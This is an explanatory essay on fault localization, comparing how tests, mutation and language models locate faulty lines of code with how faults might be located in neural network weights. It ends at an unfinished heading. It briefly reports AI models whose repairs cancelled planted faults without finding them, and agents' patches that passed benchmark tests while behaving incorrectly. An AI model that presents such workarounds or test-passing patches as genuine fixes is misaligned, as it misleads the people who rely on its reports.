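# Fault localization in neural networks compared with locating a faulty line of code

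## What is a fault in a program, and what would be one in a neural network?

Fault localization is the search for the parts of a system that are responsible for a wrong output. In software engineering, where the idea comes from, the system is a program and the parts are usually lines of code. A programmer, or a tool that computes a suspiciousness score for every line, tries to find the line that needs changing. Since about 2019, researchers have also tried to locate faulty neurons and weights in neural networks, the trained systems behind image classifiers and chatbots. The idea does not transfer straightforwardly, because a faulty line differs from what its programmer meant to write, and no programmer wrote the weights.

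### From a wrong operator to a wrong output

Programmers use the word "bug" for several different things. Zeller (2003), in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, pulls them apart. A programmer puts a defect, or fault, into the code. When the computer executes the fault, some part of the program's internal state may become wrong; Zeller calls this an infection. If the wrong state reaches the output, an observer sees a failure. A three-line program is enough to show all of this:

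```
area  = width + length
packs = round_up(area / 10)
print(packs)
```

The program should calculate how many packs of tiles a floor needs when one pack covers 10 square metres. Line 1 should multiply the room's length by its width, but it adds them. A room of 3 by 4 metres has an area of 12 square metres and needs two packs. The program stores 7 as the area, computes one pack and prints 1. The failure appears at line 3, although lines 2 and 3 are correct, because the program's state has been wrong since line 1.

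For other room sizes, the program gives the right answer despite the fault. In a room of 2 by 2 metres, the sum and the product are both 4, so the faulty line runs but stores the correct value. In a room of 2 by 3 metres, the program stores 5 instead of 6, but both numbers round up to one pack, so the customer still gets the right answer. A fault can therefore run without producing a wrong state, and a wrong state can disappear before it affects the output.

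In real software the distance is much greater. Zeller shows a single state of the GNU C compiler, a widely used program that translates source code, with 42,991 variables and 44,290 references between them. One bad reference makes the compiler crash, and a run passes through millions or billions of such states. Debugging means working back through these states to the point where a correct one turned into a wrong one. The code that executed at that point is the fault. This only works if somebody can tell correct states from wrong ones, which is easy for a variable named "area". Zeller points out that without a specification, a result can be surprising but can't be called an error.

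Zeller also says that to show a line caused a failure, a programmer must change it and see the failure disappear. The change should be as small as possible, since rewriting the whole program would also make the failure disappear. Even a small change can pass this test without removing the fault. Suppose a programmer leaves line 1 alone and changes the 10 in line 2 to a 5. All three rooms above now get the right number of packs, but a room of 10 by 10 metres gets four when it needs ten. Zeller calls such a repair a workaround, as opposed to a fix, which removes the fault. Correcting line 1 would be about as small an edit, so the programmer has to know that line 1 was meant to compute an area to tell which edit is the fix.

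### How a network computes

A neural network also runs on ordinary code, but that code is mostly generic arithmetic that does the same thing whether the answer is right or wrong. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, a large collection of numbers. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) points out that this behaviour has little to do with the control flow of the software that implements the network.

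The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function *f*:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The result *a* is the neuron's activation. A common choice for *f* is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3 and no bias, the total is −2 and the activation is 0. If the second input drops to 0, the activation rises to 1. Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph. One or more hidden layers transform the data, and the output layer gives a score for each possible answer.

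Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which adds one twist. For each word or piece of a word, the model keeps a long vector of numbers, and a layer adds to this vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call the vector the residual stream. It amounts to a running sum, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of models, gives its content at any layer as the initial vector for the input plus everything that earlier components have added:

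*h*(after layer *L*) = *h*(input) + the sum, over layers 1 to *L*, of attention output and neuron output

Attention moves information between words. In the notation of *Weight Patching* (2026), each neuron's share of the sum is its activation multiplied by one fixed row of weights. Anyone with access to the model can compute exactly what each neuron added on a given input.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to constructing transformers by hand, compares a transformer to a straight-line program, in which each layer sets certain components of the vector, no component is set twice, and later layers can use anything set earlier. The comparison seems encouraging for someone who wants to debug a transformer like a program, but it depends on a human designer carefully following these rules. Training does not enforce them, and in a trained model many layers may add to the same component.

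### How training sets the weights

Before training, the weights are usually random. The developers supply examples with known answers and a cost function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. For each weight, calculus gives the rate at which the cost *C* would change if that weight changed a little. The training algorithm then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the cost:

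new *w* = old *w* − step size × ∂*C*/∂*w*

Training adjusts all the weights at once, then repeats the process with the next batch of examples, often millions of times. The right step for one weight depends on the current values of the others, so the weights develop together. People choose the data, the architecture and the cost function, but *Mixed Signals* (Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza, 2026) describes the resulting weights as "a long list of numbers that no human chooses". Developers also cannot read these numbers like source code. Anthropic acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its Claude models do most of what they do.

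There is now an exception. In November 2026 several groups reported that language models can write the weights of small networks directly, with no training. Varam and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 fill in all 2,730 weights of a network that judges from a brain recording whether a person's eyes are open or closed. On data from 65 previously unseen people, the network reached a balanced accuracy of 0.834, similar to the 0.806 that the same architecture reached when trained on 30 people. Each weight in such a network has an author. But written weights do not look much like trained ones. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) examined game-playing networks that language models had designed and written, and found that 93% of their parameters were exactly zero and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Lehmann calls them "programs in network form".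 A mistake in one of them would be a fault in roughly the same sense as a mistake in the tile program. It is harder to say what a fault would be in a trained network.

### Three assumptions behind locating a faulty line

Tracing the wrong number of packs to the plus sign in line 1 took three things for granted:

1. The program has separable parts, which a programmer can examine one at a time.
2. One of those parts departs from what somebody intended.
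3. Changing that part removes the failure.

One can list a trained network's neurons and weights, but they may have no separate effects. For example, if a neuron produces a positive activation only when its input exceeds 1, and two earlier neurons each add 0.8 to that input, the two together activate it. Removing either one stops the activation, so each seems to account for the entire effect. In a full network, such interactions can involve thousands of neurons. Eniser and colleagues think it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to determine what a single parameter contributes to a task. They see "limited value" in identifying a single defective neuron, because the output aggregates the effects of many, and their own method identifies a set of neurons instead.

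A single weight can have very little effect on a network's behaviour. *Arachne* (2019) describes a tool that repairs networks by adjusting selected weights. To test whether the tool could find one damaged weight, Sohn, Kang and Yoo picked only weights with an above-average influence on the output and added random noise until the network's behaviour changed. They had to count the behaviour as changed if the noise affected just 0.1% of the test inputs, or 10 images out of 10,000. Larger units may be better candidates for parts, such as groups of neurons or directions, which are fixed patterns across many neurons. Choosing these units is harder if networks represent more features than they have neurons, a possibility known as superposition.

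The second assumption seems to me the weakest of the three.

Line 1 of the tile program is faulty because its plus sign does not do what the line was meant to do. No design document specifies what a weight of 0.37 in a neural network should have been. Only the network's outputs have a specification, and even that is loose. One of the networks that Sohn and colleagues trained to recognise German traffic signs classified 97.41% of 12,630 test images correctly, which leaves about 327 misread signs. Such errors are unintended, but some are expected. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) treats correctness as "a non-absolute requirement" for such systems and tolerates errors as long as their share stays within a statistical limit. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) also warns that a wrong classification need not indicate a bug.

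This way of talking can become an excuse. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) observes that many experts would call such errors features of machine learning as readily as bugs, and that presenting them as inevitable may make it harder to assign blame. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a 60 km/h speed limit has failed, however accurate it is on average. But agreeing that it failed does not establish what value any weight should have had. Nor does it help with Zeller's search for the point where a correct state turned wrong, because the activations in the hidden layers have no declared meanings, and an engineer usually cannot tell which of them went wrong first.

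The third assumption can fail in a network because it can be possible to remove a failure without identifying the fault. Varam and colleagues planted faults in small trained networks that classify brain recordings, and told language models only that a single fault existed somewhere in the weights. When the fault was visible, such as a filter multiplied by 20, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash undid it and named the exact mechanism in 83–100% of runs. Two other faults, exchanging the two outputs and swapping the left and right electrodes, left the weights looking normal. The models made no progress on these until they could test their edits, up to 30 times per run. With that feedback, Opus restored the accuracy completely and DeepSeek came close, but no model identified either fault in more than 17% of runs. Their edits happened to cancel the fault, like the 5 in line 2 of the tile program.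 This happened even in networks where the fault had a known location.

Retraining, the usual remedy, does not single out any part of the network. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) point out in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, the first version of the Arachne paper, that retraining may not correct the failure. It may also damage behaviour that was correct before.

### Does a misbehaving network contain a fault?

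In that first version, Sohn and colleagues ask whether one can say that a misbehaving network contains a fault. They write that humans commit the faults in code, whereas the misbehaviour of networks emerges and people anticipate it. Software researchers can test new tools on collections of old bugs and the edits that fixed them. Sohn and colleagues say that nobody can compile such a catalogue of causes for networks, because the causes are "not explicitly committed". They leave the question open and keep using the word "fault" for convenience.

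Sohn and colleagues kept the question when they revised the paper, but they softened the claims around it. They now accept that people make some faults in networks just as they do in code, such as choosing the wrong type of layer, and say only that a catalogue of the other kind "may not be easy" to make. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues had already catalogued the first kind in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), using 1,059 items from GitHub and Stack Overflow, two sites where programmers share code and questions. At least half of the 21 developers they surveyed were familiar with 13 of the catalogue's 15 categories.

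Whether a neural network that misreads a stop sign has a fault depends on the definition. *TopoMap* (2025) reports that Humbatova and colleagues count something as a fault only if a human mistake during development or training caused it. By that standard, a carefully built network may have no fault. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, counts any imperfection that causes a mismatch between actual and required behaviour, so it would count whatever imperfection caused the misreading. The survey lists the data, the learning program and the framework as places where a bug may exist, but not the trained weights. A more cautious term is "flaw", meaning a repeatable pattern of wrong behaviour that may or may not have a location.

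Without a catalogue, localization methods are hard to test, because a test needs a known right answer. In their first version, Sohn and colleagues produced extra failures by cutting training short, which gave them many wrong outputs but no known fault location. In the revised version, they solved this problem by deliberately damaging a weight, but only to test localization. For repair, they used errors that arise naturally after full training, since they did not need to know the location. The damaged weight is limited as a test case because it is a fault someone introduced, with an original value to restore, and naturally arising errors have no such fault behind them.

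## How do tests point to a faulty line of code?

Working back from a wrong output, as Zeller describes, requires someone who can recognise a wrong state along the way. Spectrum-based fault localization needs only a set of tests, the result of each test, and a record of the lines each test executed. A line that runs in most of the failing tests and few of the passing ones is probably related to the failures. The method adds fairly little overhead, according to a survey by de Souza, Chaim and Kon, *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), because it reuses data developers already collect during testing.

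### From test runs to a ranked list

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run every test and note whether it passes or fails.
2. Record which lines each test executes. This record is the program spectrum, also known as coverage.
3. For each line, count four numbers: the failing tests that run it (*ef*), the failing tests that don't (*nf*), the passing tests that run it (*ep*) and the passing tests that don't (*np*).
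4. Put these numbers into a formula to get the line's suspiciousness score.
5. Sort the lines by score, so that a programmer can start reading at the top.

Researchers have proposed dozens of formulas for step 4. Three of the best known are Tarantula, Ochiai and DStar. With *F* for the number of failing tests (*ef* + *nf*) and *P* for the number of passing tests (*ep* + *np*), they are:

Tarantula = (*ef*/*F*) / (*ef*/*F* + *ep*/*P*)

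Ochiai = *ef* / √(*F* × (*ef* + *ep*))

DStar = *ef*² / (*ep* + *nf*)

Tarantula compares the share of failing tests that run the line with the share of passing tests that run it. The score is high when the first share is much larger than the second, even if both are small. Ochiai, which comes from molecular biology, is the geometric mean of the share of failing tests that run the line and the share of tests running the line that fail. Both must be high for the line to score high. DStar raises the number of failing tests that run the line to a power, usually 2, and divides the result by the number of passing tests that run the line plus the number of failing tests that don't.

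For example, a program might have ten tests, four of which fail. Line A runs in all four failing tests and one passing test. Line B runs in all ten tests. Line C runs in two failing tests and no passing ones.

| Line | *ef* | *nf* | *ep* | *np* | Tarantula | Ochiai | DStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 16 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 2 |

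For line A, Tarantula gives 1 / (1 + 1/6) = 0.86, Ochiai gives 4 / √(4 × 5) = 0.89 and DStar gives 16 / 1 = 16. Only the order within a column matters, so DStar's 16 is not comparable with Ochiai's 0.89.

All three formulas rank A above B, but they differ on C. Tarantula ranks C first, because it gives the maximum score of 1 to any line that runs in at least one failing test and no passing test. Ochiai and DStar rank A above C, because two of the tests failed without running C. If the program has a single fault, that ranking is correct, since a line that didn't run can't have caused those two failures. De Souza and colleagues describe a formula that applies this reasoning more strictly, giving a score of −1 to every line that at least one failing test didn't run. But if the program has two faults, C could easily be one of them.

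Line B runs in every test, so its coverage is the same whether a test passes or fails. Tarantula gives every such line 0.5 in every program, and Ochiai gives it √(*F*/(*F* + *P*)), which depends only on how many tests fail and pass. B may well be the faulty line, but its counts would be the same if it were correct. Error-handling code causes the opposite mistake, because a correct line that runs only after something has gone wrong will run only in failing tests and look very suspicious.

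The formulas need only a list of parts, a record of which parts were active in each test, and the test results. They don't depend on what a line means or what its programmer wanted, so researchers have also applied them to neurons.

### Where the counts mislead

The method fails even on the tile program, which has only three lines and no branches. All three lines run in every test, so they always get the same score. Testing more rooms doesn't help, because each new test adds one to the same count for all three lines. Callaghan and Fischer (2023), in *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction*, call lines that run in exactly the same tests an ambiguity group. Coverage can at best identify the group that contains the fault. Every stretch of code without a branch forms such a group, unless the program crashes partway through.

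A test can also run the faulty line and still pass, as happens in the tile program with a room of 2 by 2 metres. Researchers call this coincidental correctness. Suppose line A in the table is the fault, and three more of the passing tests had run it and got the right answer by luck. Its Tarantula score would drop from 0.86 to 0.60, and its Ochiai score from 0.89 to 0.71, level with line C. De Souza and colleagues report that Masri and Assi found that such tests are common. Extra failing tests improve the ranking, but in experiments by Abreu and colleagues, it stopped improving after about six.

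Several faults at once cause a subtler problem. Callaghan and Fischer describe a short program with 26 tests and faults in lines 6, 9 and 23. One part counts the letters and digits in a string, and another uses the counts to decide whether the string is a word or a number. Tarantula, Ochiai and DStar all rank line 12 first, although it is correct. Only three tests run line 12, and all three fail, but they reach it only because of the fault in line 9. To find all three faults, a programmer reading down the list would go through an average of 1.5 correct statements with Tarantula, 6.5 with Ochiai and 8 with DStar. Ochiai and DStar probably do worse here for the same reason that they do better with a single fault. They lower a line's score for every failing test that doesn't run it, and when the failures are divided among three faults, this lowers the scores of all three faulty lines.

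Callaghan and Fischer's remedy, FLITSR, takes the top-ranked line, sets aside the failing tests that ran it, and scores the lines again on the remaining tests. It repeats this until no failing tests are left, then drops any line whose failures the other lines account for. In the example, line 23 ranks first in the second round, tied with line 22, which is correct, and line 6 ranks first in the third. Callaghan and Fischer also tested FLITSR on 326 program versions with up to 14 real faults each. In two of the five projects, it reduced by 30–90% the number of correct methods (named blocks of code) a programmer would read before reaching the faults. Results for the other three varied.

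It is unclear how much having several faults hinders localization in practice. De Souza and colleagues cite experiments in which extra faults made the first fault only about 2% harder to find, though later ones became harder to find as the number of faults grew. A programmer who fixes the top-ranked bug, reruns the tests and starts again is therefore slowed only slightly. Callaghan and Fischer reply that developers instead choose which bug to fix by how much harm it does, how long the repair will take and who is available.

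### Changing something and rerunning the tests

Line 12 in Callaghan and Fischer's example looks like a cause but is a symptom, and coverage alone doesn't show the difference. Mutation-based fault localization automates, on a large scale, Zeller's test of changing a line to see whether the failure disappears. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign or a number raised by one. It then runs the tests on each mutant and scores each line by how changing it affected the results.

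This can work even on the tile program. Suppose it has four tests, with rooms of 3 by 4, 10 by 10, 2 by 2 and 2 by 3 metres, and the first two fail. If the tool changes the plus sign in line 1 to a multiplication sign, all four tests pass. If it changes the 10 in line 2 to a 5, the 3 by 4 room passes but the 10 by 10 room still fails. The evidence against line 1 is therefore stronger than the evidence against line 2, although their coverage is identical. Without the 10 by 10 room, the two changes would look equally good, so the method still depends on having the right tests.

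The two main versions of the method differ in what they count as an effect. MUSE counts only changes between passing and failing. It scores a mutant as

(failing tests that now pass) − *w* × (passing tests that now fail)

and gives each line the average score of its mutants. The weight *w* balances the two terms, since small random changes break tests much more often than they repair them. Metallaxis uses the Ochiai formula, but instead of counting the tests that run a line, it counts the tests whose output changes when the line does. A failing test counts even if it still fails, as long as it fails differently. Each line gets the score of its most suspicious mutant.

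Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and Le Traon (2016), in *Assessing and Comparing Mutation-based Fault Localization Techniques*, show the difference between MUSE and Metallaxis on a function that should return the middle one of three numbers *x*, *y* and *z*, but on one branch returns *y* instead of *x*. Of six tests, only the one with the numbers 3, 1 and 5 fails, because the function returns 1 instead of 3. The mutants in this example only add or subtract 1, so on the faulty line they produce 2 or 0, which is still wrong. No mutant makes the test pass, so MUSE can't locate the fault. Metallaxis uses the change in output and gives the faulty line the highest score, 0.71. The function's last line, which affects every test, comes second with 0.41.

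Titcheu Chekam and colleagues then tried both methods on 30 real bugs in standard Unix tools. For 20 of these bugs, only one test failed. To find the fault, a programmer would have had to read 18% of the statements with Metallaxis and 37% with MUSE. Metallaxis placed about half of the faults among the first 10 statements and about 80% among the first 25.

Delta debugging also intervenes, but it usually changes the program's input rather than its code. It starts with one input that works and one that fails, and searches for the smallest difference that produces the failure. Suppose the tile shop's software crashes on a file of eight orders but handles an empty file. The algorithm tries the first four orders alone, then the last four, and keeps whichever half still causes the crash. After three rounds of halving, one order is left, perhaps one in which the customer wrote the length as "3,5"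 instead of "3.5". If neither half causes the crash because it requires two orders that are now in different halves, the algorithm cuts the file into smaller pieces and tries leaving out one piece at a time.

Zeller applied this procedure to the states of a running program. There, the differences are variables whose values differ between a passing and a failing run, and the result is a minimal set of values that causes the failure. This is better evidence of causation than any coverage count, but it identifies a value, and the programmer still has to find the faulty code. For example, "3,5" causes the crash, but it is a normal way to write a length in much of Europe, so the fault is in the code that reads it.

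### How well the rankings do on real bugs

For years, researchers tested these methods almost entirely on artificial faults, which they or a mutation tool had put into working programs. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, checked whether the results held for real faults. They collected 310 bugs that developers had made and fixed in open-source Java projects, then created 2,995 artificial faults in the same places by mutating the statements that the fixes had touched. They rebuilt seven localization methods on shared software and ran them on both sets.

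Their main measure was the EXAM score, which is the position of the faulty statement in the ranking divided by the number of statements. A score of 0.04 means that the programmer reads 4% of the code. These are the averages for five of the methods:

| Method | Artificial faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| DStar | 0.051 | 0.040 |
| Ochiai | 0.051 | 0.041 |
| Tarantula | 0.057 | 0.043 |
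| MUSE | 0.078 | 0.206 |

The method that did best on artificial faults ranked second to last of the seven methods on real ones. Pearson and colleagues also checked ten claims from earlier papers that one method beats another. Seven held up on artificial faults, but none did on real faults, where four comparisons were reversed and the other six showed no significant difference.

MUSE shows most clearly why artificial faults mislead. It searches for mutations that make failing tests pass. If a tool creates a fault by changing *a* + *b* to *a* − *b*, another mutation can change it back, and every failing test will pass. Almost no real bug can be undone by a single such change. Metallaxis has a different weakness. It usually ranks the real fault slightly higher than the other methods do, but about 10% of real bugs involve statements that a mutation tool can't change without stopping the program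 from compiling. Metallaxis ranks these statements last, which makes its average much worse.

This finding also casts doubt on tests of localization in neural networks that rely on planted faults, like the weights that Sohn and colleagues damaged. A method may reliably find a planted fault because of how the researchers planted it.

The choice of formula made very little difference. Ochiai and Tarantula ranked the fault equally high for 232 of the 310 real bugs. When Pearson and colleagues compared 156 variants of the methods, scores depended far more on the bug than on any other factor. After they accounted for differences between bugs, the formula explained no more than 2% of the remaining variation.

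An average of 4% sounds good until one applies it to a large program. In 10,000 statements, it means reading 400. Pearson and colleagues therefore also counted how often a faulty statement appeared near the top of the list, this time for 395 real bugs:

| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DStar | 30% | 39% | 82% |
| Metallaxis | 29% | 39% | 77% |
| Average of coverage and mutation scores | 36% | 45% | 85% |

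The hybrid in the last row, which Pearson and colleagues designed, does better because the two kinds of evidence work on different bugs. But mutation takes a lot of computing time, since the tool has to rerun the tests for every mutant. Computing the mutation scores for all the faults in the study took over 100,000 hours of processor time, or about 30 hours per fault.

These percentages also rest on a lenient measure, which counts a success when any one of the faulty statements appears, although many real fixes change several. If the programmer needs all of them, the hybrid's top-10 figure drops from 45% to 26%. Pearson and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of practitioners said that a localization tool is useful only if it ranks the fault in the top 10. Even the best of these methods fails to do that for more than half of real bugs.

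The quality of the tests also matters, and the tests in benchmarks may make the tools look more effective than they are. Just, Parnin and colleagues (2018) found in *Comparing Developer-Provided to User-Provided Tests for Fault Localization and Automated Program Repair* that automatic repair tools produced fewer correct patches, and took longer, when given users' tests instead of developers' tests.

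### What programmers do with a ranked list

All of these measures assume that a programmer reads down the list and recognises the fault on reaching it. Parnin and Orso tested that assumption on graduate students in software engineering in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011). Each student had 30 minutes to fix a bug in a version of the game Tetris with about 2,400 lines of code, and another 30 minutes to fix one in NanoXML, a library of about 4,400 lines that reads structured text files. In the main experiment, 24 students had a list of statements ranked by Tarantula for one task and ordinary debugging tools for the other.

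The students with the list were slightly faster on average, taking 12:42 minutes instead of 14:14 on Tetris and 20:16 instead of 22:30 on NanoXML, but neither difference was statistically significant. The list clearly helped only the ten strongest students, who finished both tasks, and only on Tetris, where they needed 8:51 with it and 14:28 without it. It made no clear difference to them on NanoXML, the harder task.

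With ten more students, Parnin and Orso secretly altered the rankings. For half of the group, they moved the faulty Tetris line down from position 7 to 35 and the faulty NanoXML line up from 83 to 16. If rank matters, these students should have been slower on Tetris and faster on NanoXML. They were a little slower on both, and again the differences were not significant. Ten people are too few to show that rank has no effect, but the students' behaviour suggests why it might be small: they jumped around in the list, looking for statements that fitted their own guesses about the bug. Four of the students whose faulty Tetris line had moved to position 35 still found it, through another line in the same function that now ranked third.

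The students also usually failed to recognise the fault when they saw it. Ten of them clicked on the faulty statement, but only one stopped using the tool there. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. Many said afterwards that they wanted the values of variables or an explanation of why a statement was on the list, which a score such as 0.86 does not provide.

The list did seem to have one benefit that the completion times don't show. The Tetris bug was a wrong setting for the number of ways a square block can be turned. Quite a few students without the list left that setting alone and rewrote the rotation code to get around it, which Zeller would call a workaround. None of the students who used the list did this.

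Later studies disagree about how useful the lists are. De Souza and colleagues describe an experiment by Xie and colleagues with 207 undergraduates and 17 faults, in which the list helped only when the fault was near the top, and usually made debugging slower. But Xia and colleagues gave 16 real bugs to 36 professional developers and found that the list made them faster and more successful. Perez and Abreu gave 20 master's students a graphical version of the rankings, and all of them found a bug, in seven minutes on average, while only 35% of a group without it did so within half an hour. The professionals' results are probably the better guide to working practice, and they suggest that the lists are worth having, although nobody in these studies could find the fault just by looking at the top of the list.

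### Language models that read the code

Language models can look for a bug without running the program, by reading the source code and often a user's description of the problem. Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*, gave four models a Java file and asked them to name the faulty lines. The models were GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and the bugs included the 395 real ones that Pearson and colleagues had used. The models often found some of the faulty lines, but had much more trouble naming exactly the right set. Adding the bug report helped, while asking the models to reason step by step helped only some of them. Even with the setting that controls randomness at zero, the models sometimes named different lines when the same request was repeated.

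In a large project, the harder task is finding the right file. The largest project in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python software, has nearly 12 million tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than the language models used for this task could read at once. *RGFL* (Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) first narrows the project down to candidate files. A language model then explains separately what each candidate does and how it might produce the reported symptom, and the system ranks the files by these explanations. It then does the same for the functions and classes inside the highest-ranked files. This put a correct file in first place for 85% of the bugs, compared with 71.4% for earlier systems. The system picked exactly the right functions and classes from the top three files for 69% of the bugs, up from 36%.

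These figures are not comparable with the 39% or 45% from the coverage and mutation methods, which had to find individual statements. The figures also probably understate what language models can do now, because newer models have since outperformed the ones tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

Unlike a coverage count, a language model can use a function's purpose to find a fault, as one of the bugs shows. A user of Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, reported that tables ignored the chosen number format when saved as web pages, but not when saved as other file types. An earlier system picked two functions that were related to web pages but weren't responsible. Sepidband and colleagues' system picked the function that writes the page, and explained that it never applies the user's number formats. The fix added two missing steps to that function. No test could have recorded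 the missing steps running, but a reader who knew the function's purpose could notice that it needed them.

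## Does a software bug always have one location?

To report that DStar ranked a bug in the top 10, researchers must already know where the bug is. This is easy in the original tile program, where the plus sign in line 1 is plainly wrong. For real bugs, researchers usually look up how a developer fixed the program and count the changed lines as the location. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (2023) calls this practice customary, and *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (2026) still follows it, defining the faulty lines as exactly those that the benchmark's official fix modified.

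Locating a bug by its repair assumes that the mistake was in the same place. In *The Design Space of Bug Fixes and How Developers Navigate It*, Murphy-Hill, Zimmermann and colleagues quote a warning from Endres, who relied on this assumption in a study of software errors. According to Endres, the real error sometimes lies so deep that repairing it would take too long or risk new errors, so the developer deals only with a consequence. Comparing the program with the one its developers originally intended would be more accurate, but Endres wrote that "we usually have neither the means nor the base material" to do this. Even in ordinary software, then, there may be no record of the intended program against which a line could be judged wrong.

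### Bugs that consist of a missing line

Many bugs come from a line that nobody wrote. Here is a corrected tile program, now split into two functions:

```
1  function packs_needed(width, length):
2      area = width * length
3      return round_up(area / 10)
4
5  function take_order(form):
6      packs = packs_needed(form.width, form.length)
7      print(packs)
```

Suppose a customer enters a width of 3 and, by mistake, a length of −4. The program multiplies them to get −12, divides by 10, rounds −1.2 up to −1 and prints an order for −1 packs. It should have asked the customer to check the measurements. Yet line 2 multiplies correctly, line 3 divides and rounds correctly, and no other line needs changing either. The program lacks a check:

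```
if width <= 0 or length <= 0:
    stop("Please check the measurements")
```

Some bugs, which researchers call faults of omission, consist of missing code. *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2016) reports that 30% of fixes for real faults only add code, and that in these cases the program "contains no defective statement".

No tool can rank a missing line, so a study must choose an existing line as the right answer. Pearson and colleagues choose the statement just after the code inserted by the fix, as does *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018). If the shop's developer puts the check at the top of `packs_needed`, this rule makes line 2 the faulty line, although its multiplication is correct. The study of Python programs also accepts the line before the gap if it is in the same block of code.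 *A Hybrid Approach to Fine-grained Automated Fault Localization* (2021) leaves out bugs whose fixes only insert statements, because by its definition none of the existing statements is faulty. Depending on the rule, the same tool could therefore succeed or fail on the same bug, or not be tested on it.

There may also be several equally good places for the missing code. In one of Pearson and colleagues' examples, a function checks a list of conditions and returns "true" as soon as one of them holds. The fix adds a condition at the end of the list, but it would work equally well at the beginning or in the middle. Pearson and colleagues went through all the omission faults by hand and accepted any such place as correct.

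### The caller or the function

In the tile program, a developer can put the check for negative measurements before line 2, so that `packs_needed` rejects bad numbers, or before line 6, so that `take_order` never passes them on. Either edit removes the failure. Putting the check in `packs_needed` would also protect any other part of the shop's software that calls the function. That is a design reason to put it there, but it doesn't show that the bug was in `packs_needed`.

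Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, proposes settling such cases by giving each function a written contract, which states what the caller must guarantee and what the function will deliver in return. The bug is in whichever of the two breaks the contract. For example, the bug is in `take_order` if the contract for `packs_needed` requires positive measurements, but in `packs_needed` if the contract specifies an error message for bad ones. Someone still has to choose the contract, and Meyer says there is "no absolute rule" for that, only the aim of keeping the whole program simple. Without a contract, the seven lines above don't determine which function is at fault.

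A bug in real software can often be fixed in several places. Murphy-Hill and colleagues interviewed a Microsoft engineer whose program displayed disk sizes that were far too large. The program had at least four layers. The lowest reported sizes in kilobytes, but the top one, the user interface, expected megabytes. The engineer could correct the calculation in the lowest layer or convert the number in any layer between the two. Both units are reasonable, so the bug was a mismatch between two layers that could each have been correct on its own.

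Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked the engineers what share of the bugs they fix have more than one possible solution. The median estimate was 52%, but individual answers ranged from none to all, so the median is only a rough guide.

### How often successful repairs differ

Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) provide better figures in *From Finding to Fixing*. They used three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, as agents that could search a project, edit files and run tests by themselves. The tasks were the 500 in SWE-bench Verified and 854 Java bugs from an enlarged version of Defects4J, the collection that Pearson and colleagues used. Each model attempted each task once without help and once with suspicious locations from each of three localization tools, for a total of 16,248 attempts. A repair counted as successful if it passed the benchmark's tests.

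| | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| Reference fix only adds lines | 20.0% | 28.8% |
| Reference fix has at least one place where it only adds lines | 52.4% | 63.6% |
| Successful repairs of the same bug changed different lines | 39.3% | 44.7% |
| Successful repairs of the same bug changed different files | 11.6% | 9.9% |

The last two rows cover the 1,095 cases in SWE-bench Verified and 1,851 in Defects4J where the same model repaired the same bug at least twice. The repairs were in the same files in about nine cases out of ten, but they changed different lines in roughly four out of ten. Two repairs can share most of their lines and still count as different. But each comparison is between repairs by a single model, and repairs by different models or people might vary more. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compared repairs by four models and the original developer,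 and found at least two genuinely different correct repairs for 262 of 339 tasks, though repairs can differ in content and still change the same part of the code.

Shi and colleagues also read 40 attempts in which the localization tool had named only wrong places, meaning places that the reference fix did not change. In 23 of them, the agent made its main edit in the code the tool had suggested, and nine of these repairs passed the tests.

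Bugs that need edits in several places give repairers more choice about where to edit. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave four agents 404 such bugs. Claude Code repaired 92.8% of them, but no agent edited every file in the developers' fix for more than 75.3%. So for at least 17% of the bugs, Claude Code passed the tests without editing every file the developers had changed.

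A repair can pass the tests and still be wrong. Wang (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches from three earlier tools and found that 7.8% were counted as correct even though they failed the developers' test suite. Among the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, 29.6% behaved differently from the reference fix. Some of the variation that Shi and colleagues measured is therefore probably between correct and incorrect repairs.

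### Where professional developers see the bug

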